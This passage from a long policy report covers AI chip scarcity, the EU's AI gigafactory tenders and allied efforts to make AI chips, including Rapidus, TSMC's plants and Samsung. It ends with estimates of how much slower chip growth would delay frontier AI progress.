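South Korea's government pays for chips, whereas the EU and its member states will pay for time on chips that other people own. A gigafactory goes through these steps:

1. A group of companies and investors wins the tender and signs a contract.
2. It raises the money, orders the chips and has up to 18 months to start operating.
3. EuroHPC JU checks the site, and the public buyers then pay every quarter for the computing time they have received.
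4. The owners expand the site over up to 12 months, if the EU has the money for the second phase.

The EU can commit to buying computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Member states have to commit at least as much, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique from a digital policy think tank. The owners have to fund the rest and pay the running costs. A guaranteed customer makes it easier for them to borrow, but does not provide cash for deposits to Nvidia or a builder.

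#### Why there is still no winner

The EU first needed a legal basis for supporting the gigafactories, which took effect in January 2026. The tender opened on 30 July, more than 17 months after the original announcement, and bids were due by 12 November. The organisers then changed the deadlines three times:

- In October they moved the deadline to 3 December. They had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).
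- On 5 November they gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish approving their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).
- In late November they moved the deadline for the large sites to 30 December to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

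The lack of bids in October is weak evidence of low interest, because companies often submit large bids just before the deadline. The budget problem is more serious. Under the preliminary timetable, national funding was supposed to be binding six weeks before the deadline, or by about 1 October, but on 5 November some governments still had not finished their budget procedures.

These official reasons don't include a chip shortage, but the shortage may have made bids harder to prepare. Bidders have to quote a price per chip-hour for the whole contract while chip and memory costs are changing quickly.

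The first sites are unlikely to open before 2028 unless they beat their deadlines. The preliminary timetable allowed about two months between the close of bidding and the signing of contracts. If the same gap applies under the new deadlines, the winners would sign in early spring 2027 and have until about autumn 2028 to start operating. A new building in Germany may take longer, since the average time to power there was 42 months in the Carnegie model.

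Some companies are preparing to bid anyway. Nokia, Telia, Skeleton and the cloud companies Nscale and Verda want to bid jointly to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). They have not yet chosen the Swedish site. Spain's bid brings together the national and Catalan governments, Santander, Telefónica, the builder ACS and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

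In the Czech Republic, České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague that it could expand into a gigafactory. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the company's bid, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. The project will go ahead on a smaller scale even if the company loses the tender.

#### What the chip companies have promised

The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to give the winners "seamless access" to hardware, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The platform describes the letters as a follow-up to the EU–U.S. trade deal. The published summaries do not give the number of chips, the price or the delivery date.

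A letter of intent might help a winner start talks early, but it is much weaker than an order. Nvidia looks at purchase orders and the state of the building before it allocates chips, and a gigafactory without a contract has neither an order nor a building. South Korea's 260,000 chips are also only promised, but the buyers and the number for each are specified.

### Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia

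Other allies have also done better with single publicly funded machines than with large national plans. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. It was fully open to researchers by July 2025, less than two years after the government announced the funding.

Britain's wider programme has been less steady. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that it said were unfunded, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ten months later it promised the Edinburgh project up to £750 million. It also wants to expand public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. OpenAI's paused Stargate project was private, so its chips would not have counted towards that target.

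Japan has bought chips for public research and helped companies buy their own. A national research institute opened ABCI 3.0, a machine with 6,128 H200s, in January 2025. In April 2024 the economy ministry offered five companies up to 72.5 billion yen (just under $500 million at the time) towards AI computing equipment. The largest share was for Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company. A subsidy like this takes less public money per chip than buying the chips outright, but gives the government less say over who uses them.

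Canada set out a plan worth up to C$2 billion in December 2024. Up to C$1 billion was for public computing systems, C$700 million for private data centres and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. One of the first awards, of up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian AI developer Cohere, which planned to use a new data centre in Canada run by the American company CoreWeave.

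Australia has relied more on private developers. Its national AI plan of December 2025 focused on attracting data-centre investment, and the country's largest projects have not yet been built.

The completed British, Japanese and Korean purchases range from about 5,000 to 13,000 chips. Orders of that size are small for Nvidia and can fit into one or a few existing sites. A gigafactory needs several times as many chips, a much larger power supply and private investors, any of which can delay the project.

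### Should governments buy chips?

The best argument for public purchase is that it gives access to people who could not otherwise afford the chips. At $4 an hour per chip, a university team would pay almost $2.9 million to rent 1,000 H200s for 30 days, which few research grants could cover. A national programme can give the team the same chips because its project is promising. This matters more in a shortage, when commercial customers bid up rents and take the available machines.

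The EU already does this on a smaller scale. Its 19 "AI factories", most of them attached to public supercomputers, offer free support to small companies and start-ups. One of the EU's machines, JUPITER in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Researchers who need a few hundred chips may gain more from additional machines like JUPITER than from a gigafactory that has to earn most of its income from paying customers.

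Supporters also hope that government purchases will secure a place in the queue for chips. A government can promise to buy for several years, which makes a project safer for lenders and may help the project order chips earlier. But under Nvidia's stated rule, a government gets no priority over a company that ordered first. Any chips the government gets may leave fewer for another ally.

#### Chips age quickly

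The Carnegie model assumes that owners replace their chips every four years. If South Korea had spent all of its 1.46 trillion won on equipment with that lifespan, each month the equipment sat unused after delivery would have wasted about 30 billion won, or $23 million. Governments therefore risk wasting money if they buy chips before the data centre is ready.

This objection looked stronger before 2026, when H100 rents rose even though the chip was three years old. Early buyers therefore still owned something valuable. A government that buys near the end of the shortage may not do as well.

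The EU's approach leaves most of this risk with the owners, because the public buyers pay only for computing time. The owners can also choose newer chips for the expansion. However, a slow project's share of the world's AI compute shrinks as other countries keep building. If the world total continues to grow about 2.5-fold a year, it will be more than ten times as large in autumn 2028 as it was in early 2026. The planned 600,000 H100 equivalents would then be less than 0.5 per cent of the total.

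#### Buyers still depend on the same suppliers

Publicly funded data centres can reduce a country's dependence on American cloud companies, but so far they have mostly used American chips. All of South Korea's 260,000 chips are from Nvidia, and the EU's three letters of intent are with American companies. The EU encourages gigafactories to consider European chips, particularly for the expansion, but does not require their use.

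Independence is difficult for sites that use American chips. EuroHPC JU's preliminary conditions require each site to be "immune from extraterritorial interferences", but owners who buy American chips also have to comply with any American restrictions on using them. These requirements could conflict if Washington banned a type of customer that European law allowed.

Some American cloud companies may also become the gigafactories' largest customers. Open Future points out that the tender lets hyperscalers rent capacity, run their own services on it and avoid some of the sovereignty conditions. The gigafactories' owners would have to show how they plan to attract more European customers over time. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, considers the gigafactories closer to a subsidy for private companies than to a traditional public resource.

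That describes the funding fairly, but a subsidy could still be worthwhile because a European owner would decide who gets the remaining capacity and public buyers would have a guaranteed share. The benefit would be small if one American company rented most of the site for many years.

#### Nobody knows how much Europeans will use

Open Future mainly doubts whether European companies and researchers will need this much computing power. The 76 early proposals are poor evidence of demand, because they came from organisations that wanted to host a gigafactory, and submitting one took little effort. The tender calls for better evidence, such as contracts or letters from future customers.

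Even those can overstate demand. Multiverse Computing belongs to the Spanish consortium and has also agreed to use capacity at the Czech site. It may need both, but if several bidders list the same customers, their combined forecasts will exceed actual demand, as the cloud companies' forecasts to TSMC do.

South Korea's smaller purchases carry less of this risk, because the government can see how many applicants it turns away before it buys more. The EU could get a similar benefit by making the second of its two phases depend on how much people use the first. In the preliminary plan, the second phase depends mainly on whether EU money is available.

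### Did any government get chips sooner than a private buyer?

South Korea is the allied government most likely to have secured chips by buying them. Its first chips arrived about seven months after the May 2025 budget and about five months after the ministry announced the operators. Late that year, customers were waiting for 3.6 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so five months seems quick for an order of mostly B200s, which are Blackwell chips.

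However, the operators were established cloud companies that could have ordered the chips without the state, and they received their own 2,680 chips through the same purchase. Nearly a quarter of the chips ordered were H200s, which Nvidia reportedly had in stock. The available reports do not show how many of the first chips to arrive were B200s. We cannot tell whether the government's involvement helped without knowing the delivery time for a similar private order.

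The government also lost time before it could order. It announced its plan in February 2025 but did not have operators until July. A private company with cash and a data centre could have ordered in February and, with the same five-month wait, received its first chips in July.

Nvidia's larger promise may have improved South Korea's place in the queue. Evidence for this would be Samsung or Hyundai getting its chips sooner than a similar company in Germany or Japan that ordered at the same time, but neither Nvidia nor the companies have published order and delivery dates. Samsung might get its chips sooner anyway, because Nvidia needs the memory it makes.

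Public involvement has so far slowed projects in the EU. A company that waits for the tender result before ordering chips will join the queue in 2027, behind competitors that ordered in 2025 or 2026. České Radiokomunikace avoided some of that delay by starting its data centre without waiting for the EU's decision.

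## Can allies make their own AI chips?

Public data centres in South Korea and the EU will run mostly on American chips, so several allied governments are also funding their own chips and factories. South Korea is the only treaty ally whose companies can already make both the processor and the memory of a modern AI chip. Japan has put about $15 billion into a new chipmaker, Rapidus, but in December 2026 the company postponed its AI chips to 2028 or later. Europe has several chip designers but no factory that makes advanced AI chips for them.

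### Who can do which step

| Step | Treaty allies that can do it now | What they lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada | Design tools that do not come mainly from American companies |
| Software | The same countries, each for its own chips | Developers who already know the chip |
| Fabrication at 5 nanometres or finer | South Korea | Enough customers to keep up with TSMC |
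| HBM | South Korea | Spare capacity |
| Advanced packaging | South Korea, with trial lines in Japan | The scale of TSMC's lines in Taiwan |

Intel's factory in Ireland is the most advanced in the EU, but it mainly makes Intel's own processors, and Ireland is not a treaty ally.

Software is an obstacle for new chip companies. Before a chip can run a model, a program called a compiler must turn the model into instructions for that chip's arithmetic units. Nvidia has built such tools since 2007 under the name CUDA, and most AI developers have learned to use them. A new chip company has to write its own tools and then persuade customers to test them. The Korean company LG spent seven months evaluating a chip from the Korean start-up FuriosaAI before adopting it in July 2025.

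### Designers in allied countries

FuriosaAI's chip, RNGD, runs finished models and is not meant for training very large ones. It has about a quarter of the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, but it draws only 180 watts. In 2025 the company turned down an $800 million takeover offer from Meta. FuriosaAI's Korean rival Rebellions raised $250 million that September. Rebellions' newest chip at the time, Rebel-Quad, had about the same peak speed and memory as an H200.

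Britain's Arm, which the Japanese company SoftBank controls, designs the processor cores inside many AI servers, including Nvidia's. Britain's best-known accelerator company, Graphcore, raised about $700 million but sold few chips, and SoftBank bought it in 2024. In France, VSORA raised $46 million in 2025 and later that year sent its Jotunn8 chip to TSMC for manufacture. SiPearl, another French company, designs a central processor for European supercomputers. This processor is useful alongside an accelerator but does not replace one.

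Japan's economy ministry funds AI chip development at Fujitsu and IBM Japan, and TrendForce relays a report that Rapidus is the likely manufacturer.

### A local design still needs wafers and memory

TSMC makes FuriosaAI's RNGD and VSORA's Jotunn8 on its 5-nanometre lines, and both chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The two companies therefore compete with Nvidia for wafers, packaging and memory, but place much smaller orders. Using an older process only partly eases this competition, because TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production.

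Rebellions avoids TSMC by having Samsung make its chips, but its Rebel-Quad chip still needs four stacks of HBM. Some designers leave out HBM and keep the model's weights in memory cells on the processor itself, but this uses many more wafers. Graphcore's last chip before the takeover held 0.9 gigabytes this way. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. It fits on a single H200 but would need at least 78 of the Graphcore chips.

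A locally designed chip adds to the world's computing power only if it does more computation per wafer or memory stack than the chip it displaces. But it does change who allocates the finished chips. For example, FuriosaAI could serve Korean hospitals first, which Nvidia has little reason to do.

### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 with 7.3 billion yen, about $50 million. At the time, the most advanced logic chips made in Japan were 40-nanometre, according to the Government of Japan's *Technology for Semiconductors* (2024). Rapidus set out to skip the generations in between and make 2-nanometre chips by 2027, using technology licensed from IBM.

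Most of Rapidus's funding comes from the Japanese government, which had promised 1.8 trillion yen by November 2025. The government planned to add another 1 trillion yen over two years and guarantee more than 2 trillion yen of private loans, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Rapidus May Start Building 2nd Chip Plant in FY 2027* (2025). Private investors put in 167.6 billion yen in February 2026.

Rapidus opened a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and made a working 2-nanometre transistor that July. To design chips for the factory, customers need a process design kit, a set of rules and models that describes what the factory can make. Rapidus had planned to release two kits in the year to March 2027, one for cars and robots and one for AI data centres. It now expects to deliver the AI kit around 2028 because customers keep raising their requirements, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited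 in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026).

Standard chips should still go into production between October 2027 and March 2028, probably in small numbers. A Rapidus spokesperson said that other chips would wait until the year ending March 2029 or later, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Even that may be optimistic, because although designers can begin with a preliminary design kit, they normally need the final one before they commit to a design, and must then make and check test chips.

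Rapidus attributes the delay to its customers, but its factory may also be having trouble. Faisal mentions reports that Rapidus missed a summer target for working SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was rising slowly. The SRAM problem particularly affects AI accelerators because they use a lot of it.

#### Who would buy from Rapidus?

By March 2026, Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and had quoted preliminary prices to about ten of them, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Secures ¥167.6B Private Funding* (2026). In July it still had no firm order for large volumes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

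The shortage should help Rapidus find customers. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that TSMC would keep most of the market, but that the other 20% included many companies that could not get capacity from it because they placed small orders or were a low priority. A small chip designer in an allied country fits that description. Rapidus wants to attract such customers by offering short production times and processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches.

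But *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), Chinese trade site 半导体行业观察's version of the Reuters story, also quotes an executive at one potential customer who feared that a company that left TSMC could not return if Rapidus failed. The shortage makes this fear more reasonable, since TSMC could easily sell the abandoned capacity.

Rapidus also wants to do its own packaging. *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) describes packaging as central to the company's plans. The company's engineers have made a prototype base layer on a panel 600 millimetres square, about five times the area of a standard wafer. That would be useful as AI packages get bigger, but the prototype is still far from a working packaging line.

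### TSMC's plants in Japan and Germany

| New plant | Finest process | Planned wafers a month | Start of production | Could it make frontier accelerators? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC, Kumamoto 1 | 12 nm | 55,000 | December 2024 | No |
| TSMC, Dresden | 12 nm | 40,000 | Planned for late 2027 | No |
| TSMC, Kumamoto 2 | 3 nm | 15,000 | Planned for 2028 | Yes |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | 6,000, rising to 25,000 | AI chips in the year to March 2029 or later | Yes, if the process works |

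TSMC made Nvidia's V100 of 2017 on a 12-nanometre process, so the chip is a good guide to what a 12-nanometre plant could make. It was about an eighth as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. A company could fill a data centre with such chips, but the electricity bill would be very high.

TSMC's Dresden plant is meant to make chips for cars and industry. TSMC owns 70% of the project, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. Germany is contributing €5 billion of the total cost of more than €10 billion. In return, the owners have agreed to put certain EU orders first in a supply crisis. This is a stronger right than any ally has over Nvidia's chips, but it covers chips that aren't suited to AI. Construction was on schedule in October 2025, according to Dolphin Research's summary of a TSMC earnings call.

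Japan's government is subsidising both of TSMC's Kumamoto plants with 1.2 trillion yen, or $7.8 billion, according to TechNode's *TSMC begins construction of Kumamoto second fab with $13.9 billion investment* (2025). The first plant makes image sensors and other older types of chips. Its 28-nanometre lines sat idle at times because of weak demand for car chips, and TSMC's Japanese subsidiary lost NT$6.2 billion, about $200 million, over one period that TrendForce covers.

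TSMC originally planned to make chips of about 6 nanometres at its second plant in Japan. It switched to 3 nanometres in early 2026, which made the plant a possible source of AI chips. TSMC may also have cut the plant's planned output. In 2024 Toyota, a minority owner, put the two plants' combined capacity at more than 100,000 wafers a month, which implies at least 45,000 for the second plant if the first made 55,000. The plan Taiwan's government approved in March 2026 is for 15,000, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026).

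Most of those wafers may not go to Japanese designers. Few Japanese companies design such advanced chips, and the plant is expected to serve as a backup for TSMC's main 3-nanometre site in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report relayed by TrendForce. By 2028 the biggest AI companies will probably have moved their newest chips to 2 nanometres.

### How long would 100,000 accelerators take?

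A plant like Kumamoto 2 could make enough wafers for a European gigafactory fairly quickly. Assume that the chips are Nvidia's Rubins, that the plant makes nothing else and that it has reached full output. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the phone makers' 437,000 wafers would be enough for 700,000 Rubins, so:

437,000 ÷ 4 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 0.156 wafers per chip

100,000 × 0.156 ≈ 15,600 wafers

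That is about one month's production at Kumamoto 2. If a chip made by Rapidus needed the same number of wafers, the Hokkaido plant would take about 19 days to produce them at 25,000 wafers a month, or two and a half months at 6,000.

The true number may be lower. A wafer fits roughly 60 dies of the largest size a lithography machine can print, and each Rubin uses two. If two-thirds of the dies worked, a wafer would yield 20 Rubins, and 100,000 would take 5,000 wafers, or ten days of production at Kumamoto. Chiam and colleagues may also have counted the central processors and networking chips in the same servers.

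The start date matters far more than this difference. Reuters' *TSMC plans 3-nanometre chip production launch in Japan in 2028* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to install the equipment and begin production in the same year, so the first wafers are likely to come late in 2028. If the plant starts that October at a fifth of its full output, or 3,000 wafers a month, it would need just over five months to make 15,600 wafers. After packaging and testing, the chips might be ready in mid-2029. They would also need 800,000 stacks of HBM from South Korea or Micron, and TSMC would probably package them in Taiwan.

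A German or Japanese buyer would have no special claim on the finished chips either, because Nvidia would still decide who got them. The plant would help allies mainly by adding to the world's supply. At full output it would make 180,000 wafers a year, at most about a sixth of what all of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines produced in 2026.

### Samsung's foundry

Samsung comes closest to being a complete supplier in an allied country, since it makes advanced processors and HBM and can package them together. It already makes 2-nanometre chips, and in July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. It plans to make the Tesla chips in Texas, so the contract will do little to increase production in South Korea.

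Samsung's main problem has been keeping yields high and steady. An analyst at Iwai Securities, discussing Rapidus's prospects, said that even Samsung was struggling. This is discouraging for Rapidus, because Samsung has decades of experience and its own phones to fill its production lines. An allied government might get a second supplier more cheaply by paying designers to adapt their chips to Samsung's existing process than by paying for another factory.

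### The EU's AI chip programme

The EU is trying to create demand for European designs. Its 2026 programme has about €140 million of EU money, and national governments may match it, according to Ceccarelli (2026), in *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a presentation from the European Commission. The money comes in three stages:

1. Up to ten projects receive as much as €1 million each to put a European chip on a working circuit board. They have six months to build it, followed by two months of tests.
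2. The designers whose chips do best compete for about €60 million to develop complete server racks.
3. A group of AI factories and European cloud companies spends €70 million on testing the systems and buying the best ones.

Applications for the first and third stages closed on 23 September 2026, and projects should begin in early 2027. The whole programme takes about 42 months, so the last systems would be running around mid-2030.

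To enter, a company must already have sent its design to a commercial foundry and must have sample chips by about the end of 2026. This excludes companies that have only a proposal, but it also means that the programme does nothing to expand manufacturing. The winners will probably still depend on TSMC or Samsung.

Even with national money, the programme's total of €280 million is only about 2% of what Japan has given Rapidus. The €70 million for buyers would pay for roughly 2,000 Nvidia chips at the usual $40,000 each, including their share of a server. Despite its small budget, the programme is well designed, because buyers test every chip on the same tasks, which they choose themselves. Chip start-ups often fail for lack of a first large customer, and a good test result could help them find one.

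### Make everything, control one step, or buy?

Ceccarelli argues that Europe needs the whole supply chain, from chip design to finished racks, because it now gets nearly all its AI hardware from a few foreign suppliers. Export controls, a supply disruption or a sudden price increase could cut it off. Japan's government also worries about what China might do to Taiwan. If a war stopped TSMC's factories there, enough advanced chips would not be available at any price, so even a small plant in Hokkaido would be very valuable.

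Losing a single foreign supplier can still stop a country's chip production. Rapidus depends on Dutch lithography machines, IBM's technology and American design software, and its AI chips would need HBM from Korean or American companies. American export rules could also cover those chips, just as they cover chips from Taiwan. Self-sufficiency makes more sense for a group of allies than for one country. Japanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch machines could together keep some production going without Taiwan if their governments kept trading with one another in a crisis.

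In *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?* (2026), Christopher Cytera of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, would rather Europe strengthened the chipmaking steps that others cannot do without. He recommends judging an investment by whether it makes Europe "harder to bypass". He praises NanoIC, a €2.5 billion pilot line that the Belgian research centre imec opened in February 2026, where companies can try out processes beyond 2 nanometres before they build factories. This approach costs far less than copying TSMC and builds on what Europe already does well.

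However, controlling one step of chip production does not guarantee a country chips. The Netherlands had ASML throughout the shortage, but there is no public evidence that Dutch buyers got chips sooner because of it. South Korea may have benefited more from its memory makers, because they sell HBM directly to Nvidia, whereas ASML sells its machines to TSMC, which does not decide who gets the finished accelerators.

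Buying from abroad is the cheapest way to get good chips in normal times. Nvidia can spread the cost of each design over millions of chips, which no national champion could do. TrendForce puts the cost of the Kumamoto 2 factory at roughly $17 billion, which would buy 425,000 accelerators and their share of the servers. The factory would produce wafers for many years, but its owner would still need designs, memory and customers. For most allies, buying or renting is the only realistic way to run frontier models before 2030.

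Buyers of AI chips face both waits for supply and changes in the law, as customers in Thailand and Singapore found in November 2026. A local factory would have offered little protection against the new licence rule. It would have helped more in a long production shortage, but only if the country had started building it around 2022, before most governments knew they would need one.

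## Does chip scarcity slow frontier AI, or change who builds it and how?

Chip scarcity probably slows frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though progress sped up during the first years of the shortage. If developers' computing power doubled each year instead of tripling, a simple calculation gives a delay of about two months a year. The delay rises to seven months if research into better methods depends entirely on chips. Scarcity also favours companies that ordered chips early, and the five AI developers with the most computing power are all American-owned.

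### Three views

CNAS argues that scarcity slows progress. A developer without enough chips has to limit customers' use, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. CNAS expects each of these to reduce the developer's revenue, slow its progress and weaken it against competitors.

Others think scarcity pushes developers to get more out of each chip. Bryan Catanzaro, whose team at Nvidia builds the Nemotron models that anyone can download, told Goldman that the team made them efficient because it could not get enough GPUs.

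Frontier work may also continue at much the same pace but in fewer companies and countries. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the bank Maybank, expects something like this in China. He told Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed because they had invested early in data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from these rivals. But Ho also expects new Chinese models to arrive more slowly, so scarcity could both slow frontier work and concentrate it in fewer companies.

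### How much delay would slower chip growth cause?

Researchers often measure progress in "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs half as many calculations to produce an equally good model, it doubles effective compute without any new chips. The yearly growth rates multiply in the same way:

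growth in effective compute = growth in hardware × growth in efficiency

Efficiency is the harder of the two to measure. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first used results from many standard tests to place AI models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family used one training recipe at several sizes, so the differences within it show what extra compute achieves on its own. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The best models of successive years improved by another 0.297 points a year that extra compute could not explain. The efficiency gain is therefore:

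e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

Suppose hardware has been growing threefold a year, and a shortage cuts that to twofold:

- Before the shortage: 3 × 6 = 18 times a year
- During the shortage: 2 × 6 = 12 times a year

Growth compounds, so the delay depends on the logarithms of these numbers. Progress that used to take 12 months now takes 12 × (ln 18 ÷ ln 12), or about 14 months. If the slower pace lasts, a model that was three years away would arrive about six months late.

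The answer depends heavily on the estimate of how much efficiency improves each year. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times, where 1 means no improvement. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute growth, hardware tripling | Effective compute growth, hardware doubling | Delay per year of progress |
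| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 times | 2 times | 7 months |
| 2 times | 6 times | 4 times | 3.5 months |
| 6 times | 18 times | 12 times | 2 months |
| 10 times | 30 times | 20 times | 1.6 months |
| 50 times | 150 times | 100 times | 1.1 months |

The range is wide because there is little data. Developers keep most of their training figures secret. The two older LLaMA families imply efficiency gains of four or five times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20 times, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Companies sometimes tune models to do well on standard tests, which would make efficiency appear to grow faster than it does.

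Much of the gain may come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44 times in six years, or only 1.9 times a year. The experiments used very little compute and left out the later stages of training, so they may miss gains that frontier developers get.

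### Why two months may be too low

The calculation treats efficiency as something that improves by itself. In practice, researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures capability by "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, efficiency improves only as fast as the supply of compute for experiments allows, so halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon.

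This makes a large difference to the earlier example. Going from threefold to twofold growth is a 37% fall on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency growth also falls 37% on that scale, it drops from sixfold to about 3.1-fold a year. Effective compute then grows about 6.2-fold a year (2 × 3.1), and 12 months of progress takes 19 months, a delay of seven months instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. If compute kept growing on its earlier trend, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033, and would delay 80% reliability by seven years.

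Those forecasts assume that research into better methods also needs more and more chips, which the researchers did not test. They found that capability rises steadily with training compute in two families of models, but this is little evidence that the same holds for research. They treated compute as the only input partly because this simplified the mathematics, and they note that their forecasting model rules out a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve their own software without more hardware.

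People, and increasingly AI systems, also contribute ideas and write code. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a company that loses half its research compute but keeps its staff progresses about 27% more slowly. If labour and compute had been growing at the same rate and only compute growth slowed, the delay in the earlier example would be roughly four months a year. That seems a more sensible central guess than two or seven months, although the exponents are also uncertain.

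METR, a research group that tests AI systems, attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50%, because Anthropic would also have increased its research compute so that its faster researchers could test their ideas. If so, a chip shortage would limit how much a company gains from automating its research.

Some new methods also bring larger gains in larger training runs. In an experiment cited by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older neural network design at 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A developer limited to small runs therefore benefits less from the same published method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect does little to hold back leading companies. It may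 hold back small developers in allied countries more.

#### Customers need chips too

Growing customer demand can also take chips from research. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 30 to serve customers. A year later it has 200 units, but customers need 90. Its research compute has grown from 70 to 110 units, a factor of about 1.6, while its total compute has doubled. With efficiency growing sixfold, the delay is about three and a half months instead of two.

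A developer short of chips can protect its research by limiting customers, as Anthropic did in March 2026, but it then loses revenue that would have helped pay for its next order of chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described dividing GPUs within the company as "pain and suffering", according to Goldman.

### Did progress slow during the shortage?

Frontier AI progress sped up in 2024 despite the chip scarcity. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on an index combining many tests rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time-horizon measure also accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

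This shows that the chip shortage did not halt frontier AI progress. It does not show that the shortage had no effect, because developers' compute was still growing quickly and progress might have been faster with more of it. The index comparison also covers only models up to late 2025, before logic wafers and memory became the tightest limits.

#### Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence that efficiency can replace chips comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed a large part of the recent gains in AI capabilities to better algorithms and disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

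OpenAI appears to have used far more. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, more than nine times the level that most of the year's Claude models stayed below. The estimate comes from outside OpenAI, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic benefits from appearing efficient, so its account deserves some caution. But McCandlish also argued for a lower regulatory threshold, 10^25 calculations, which would cover more of Anthropic's models and might affect the company more than most of its competitors. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports the same explanation, that more efficient training let models become more capable with the same compute or less.

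The 10^26 figure counts the calculations used to train a model, but Anthropic also uses chips to run experiments and serve customers. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important foundation for AI research and development.

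Anthropic also paid heavily to get more chips at short notice. Its compute and infrastructure costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that this included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay that premium if it could easily have replaced chips with better methods.

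#### Nemotron

Catanzaro's account of Nemotron is direct evidence that a shortage can change what researchers work on. It does not show how much the shortage sped up efficiency gains, because there was no Nemotron team with all the GPUs it wanted to compare against. His team still complained that its limits were too low. Efficient models also cost less to run, so developers would have worked on them even with plenty of chips.

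Scarcity therefore seems to push researchers to work on efficiency, but the gains don't seem to make up fully for the missing chips. A developer with more chips can apply efficient methods to them too.

### Who can stay at the frontier?

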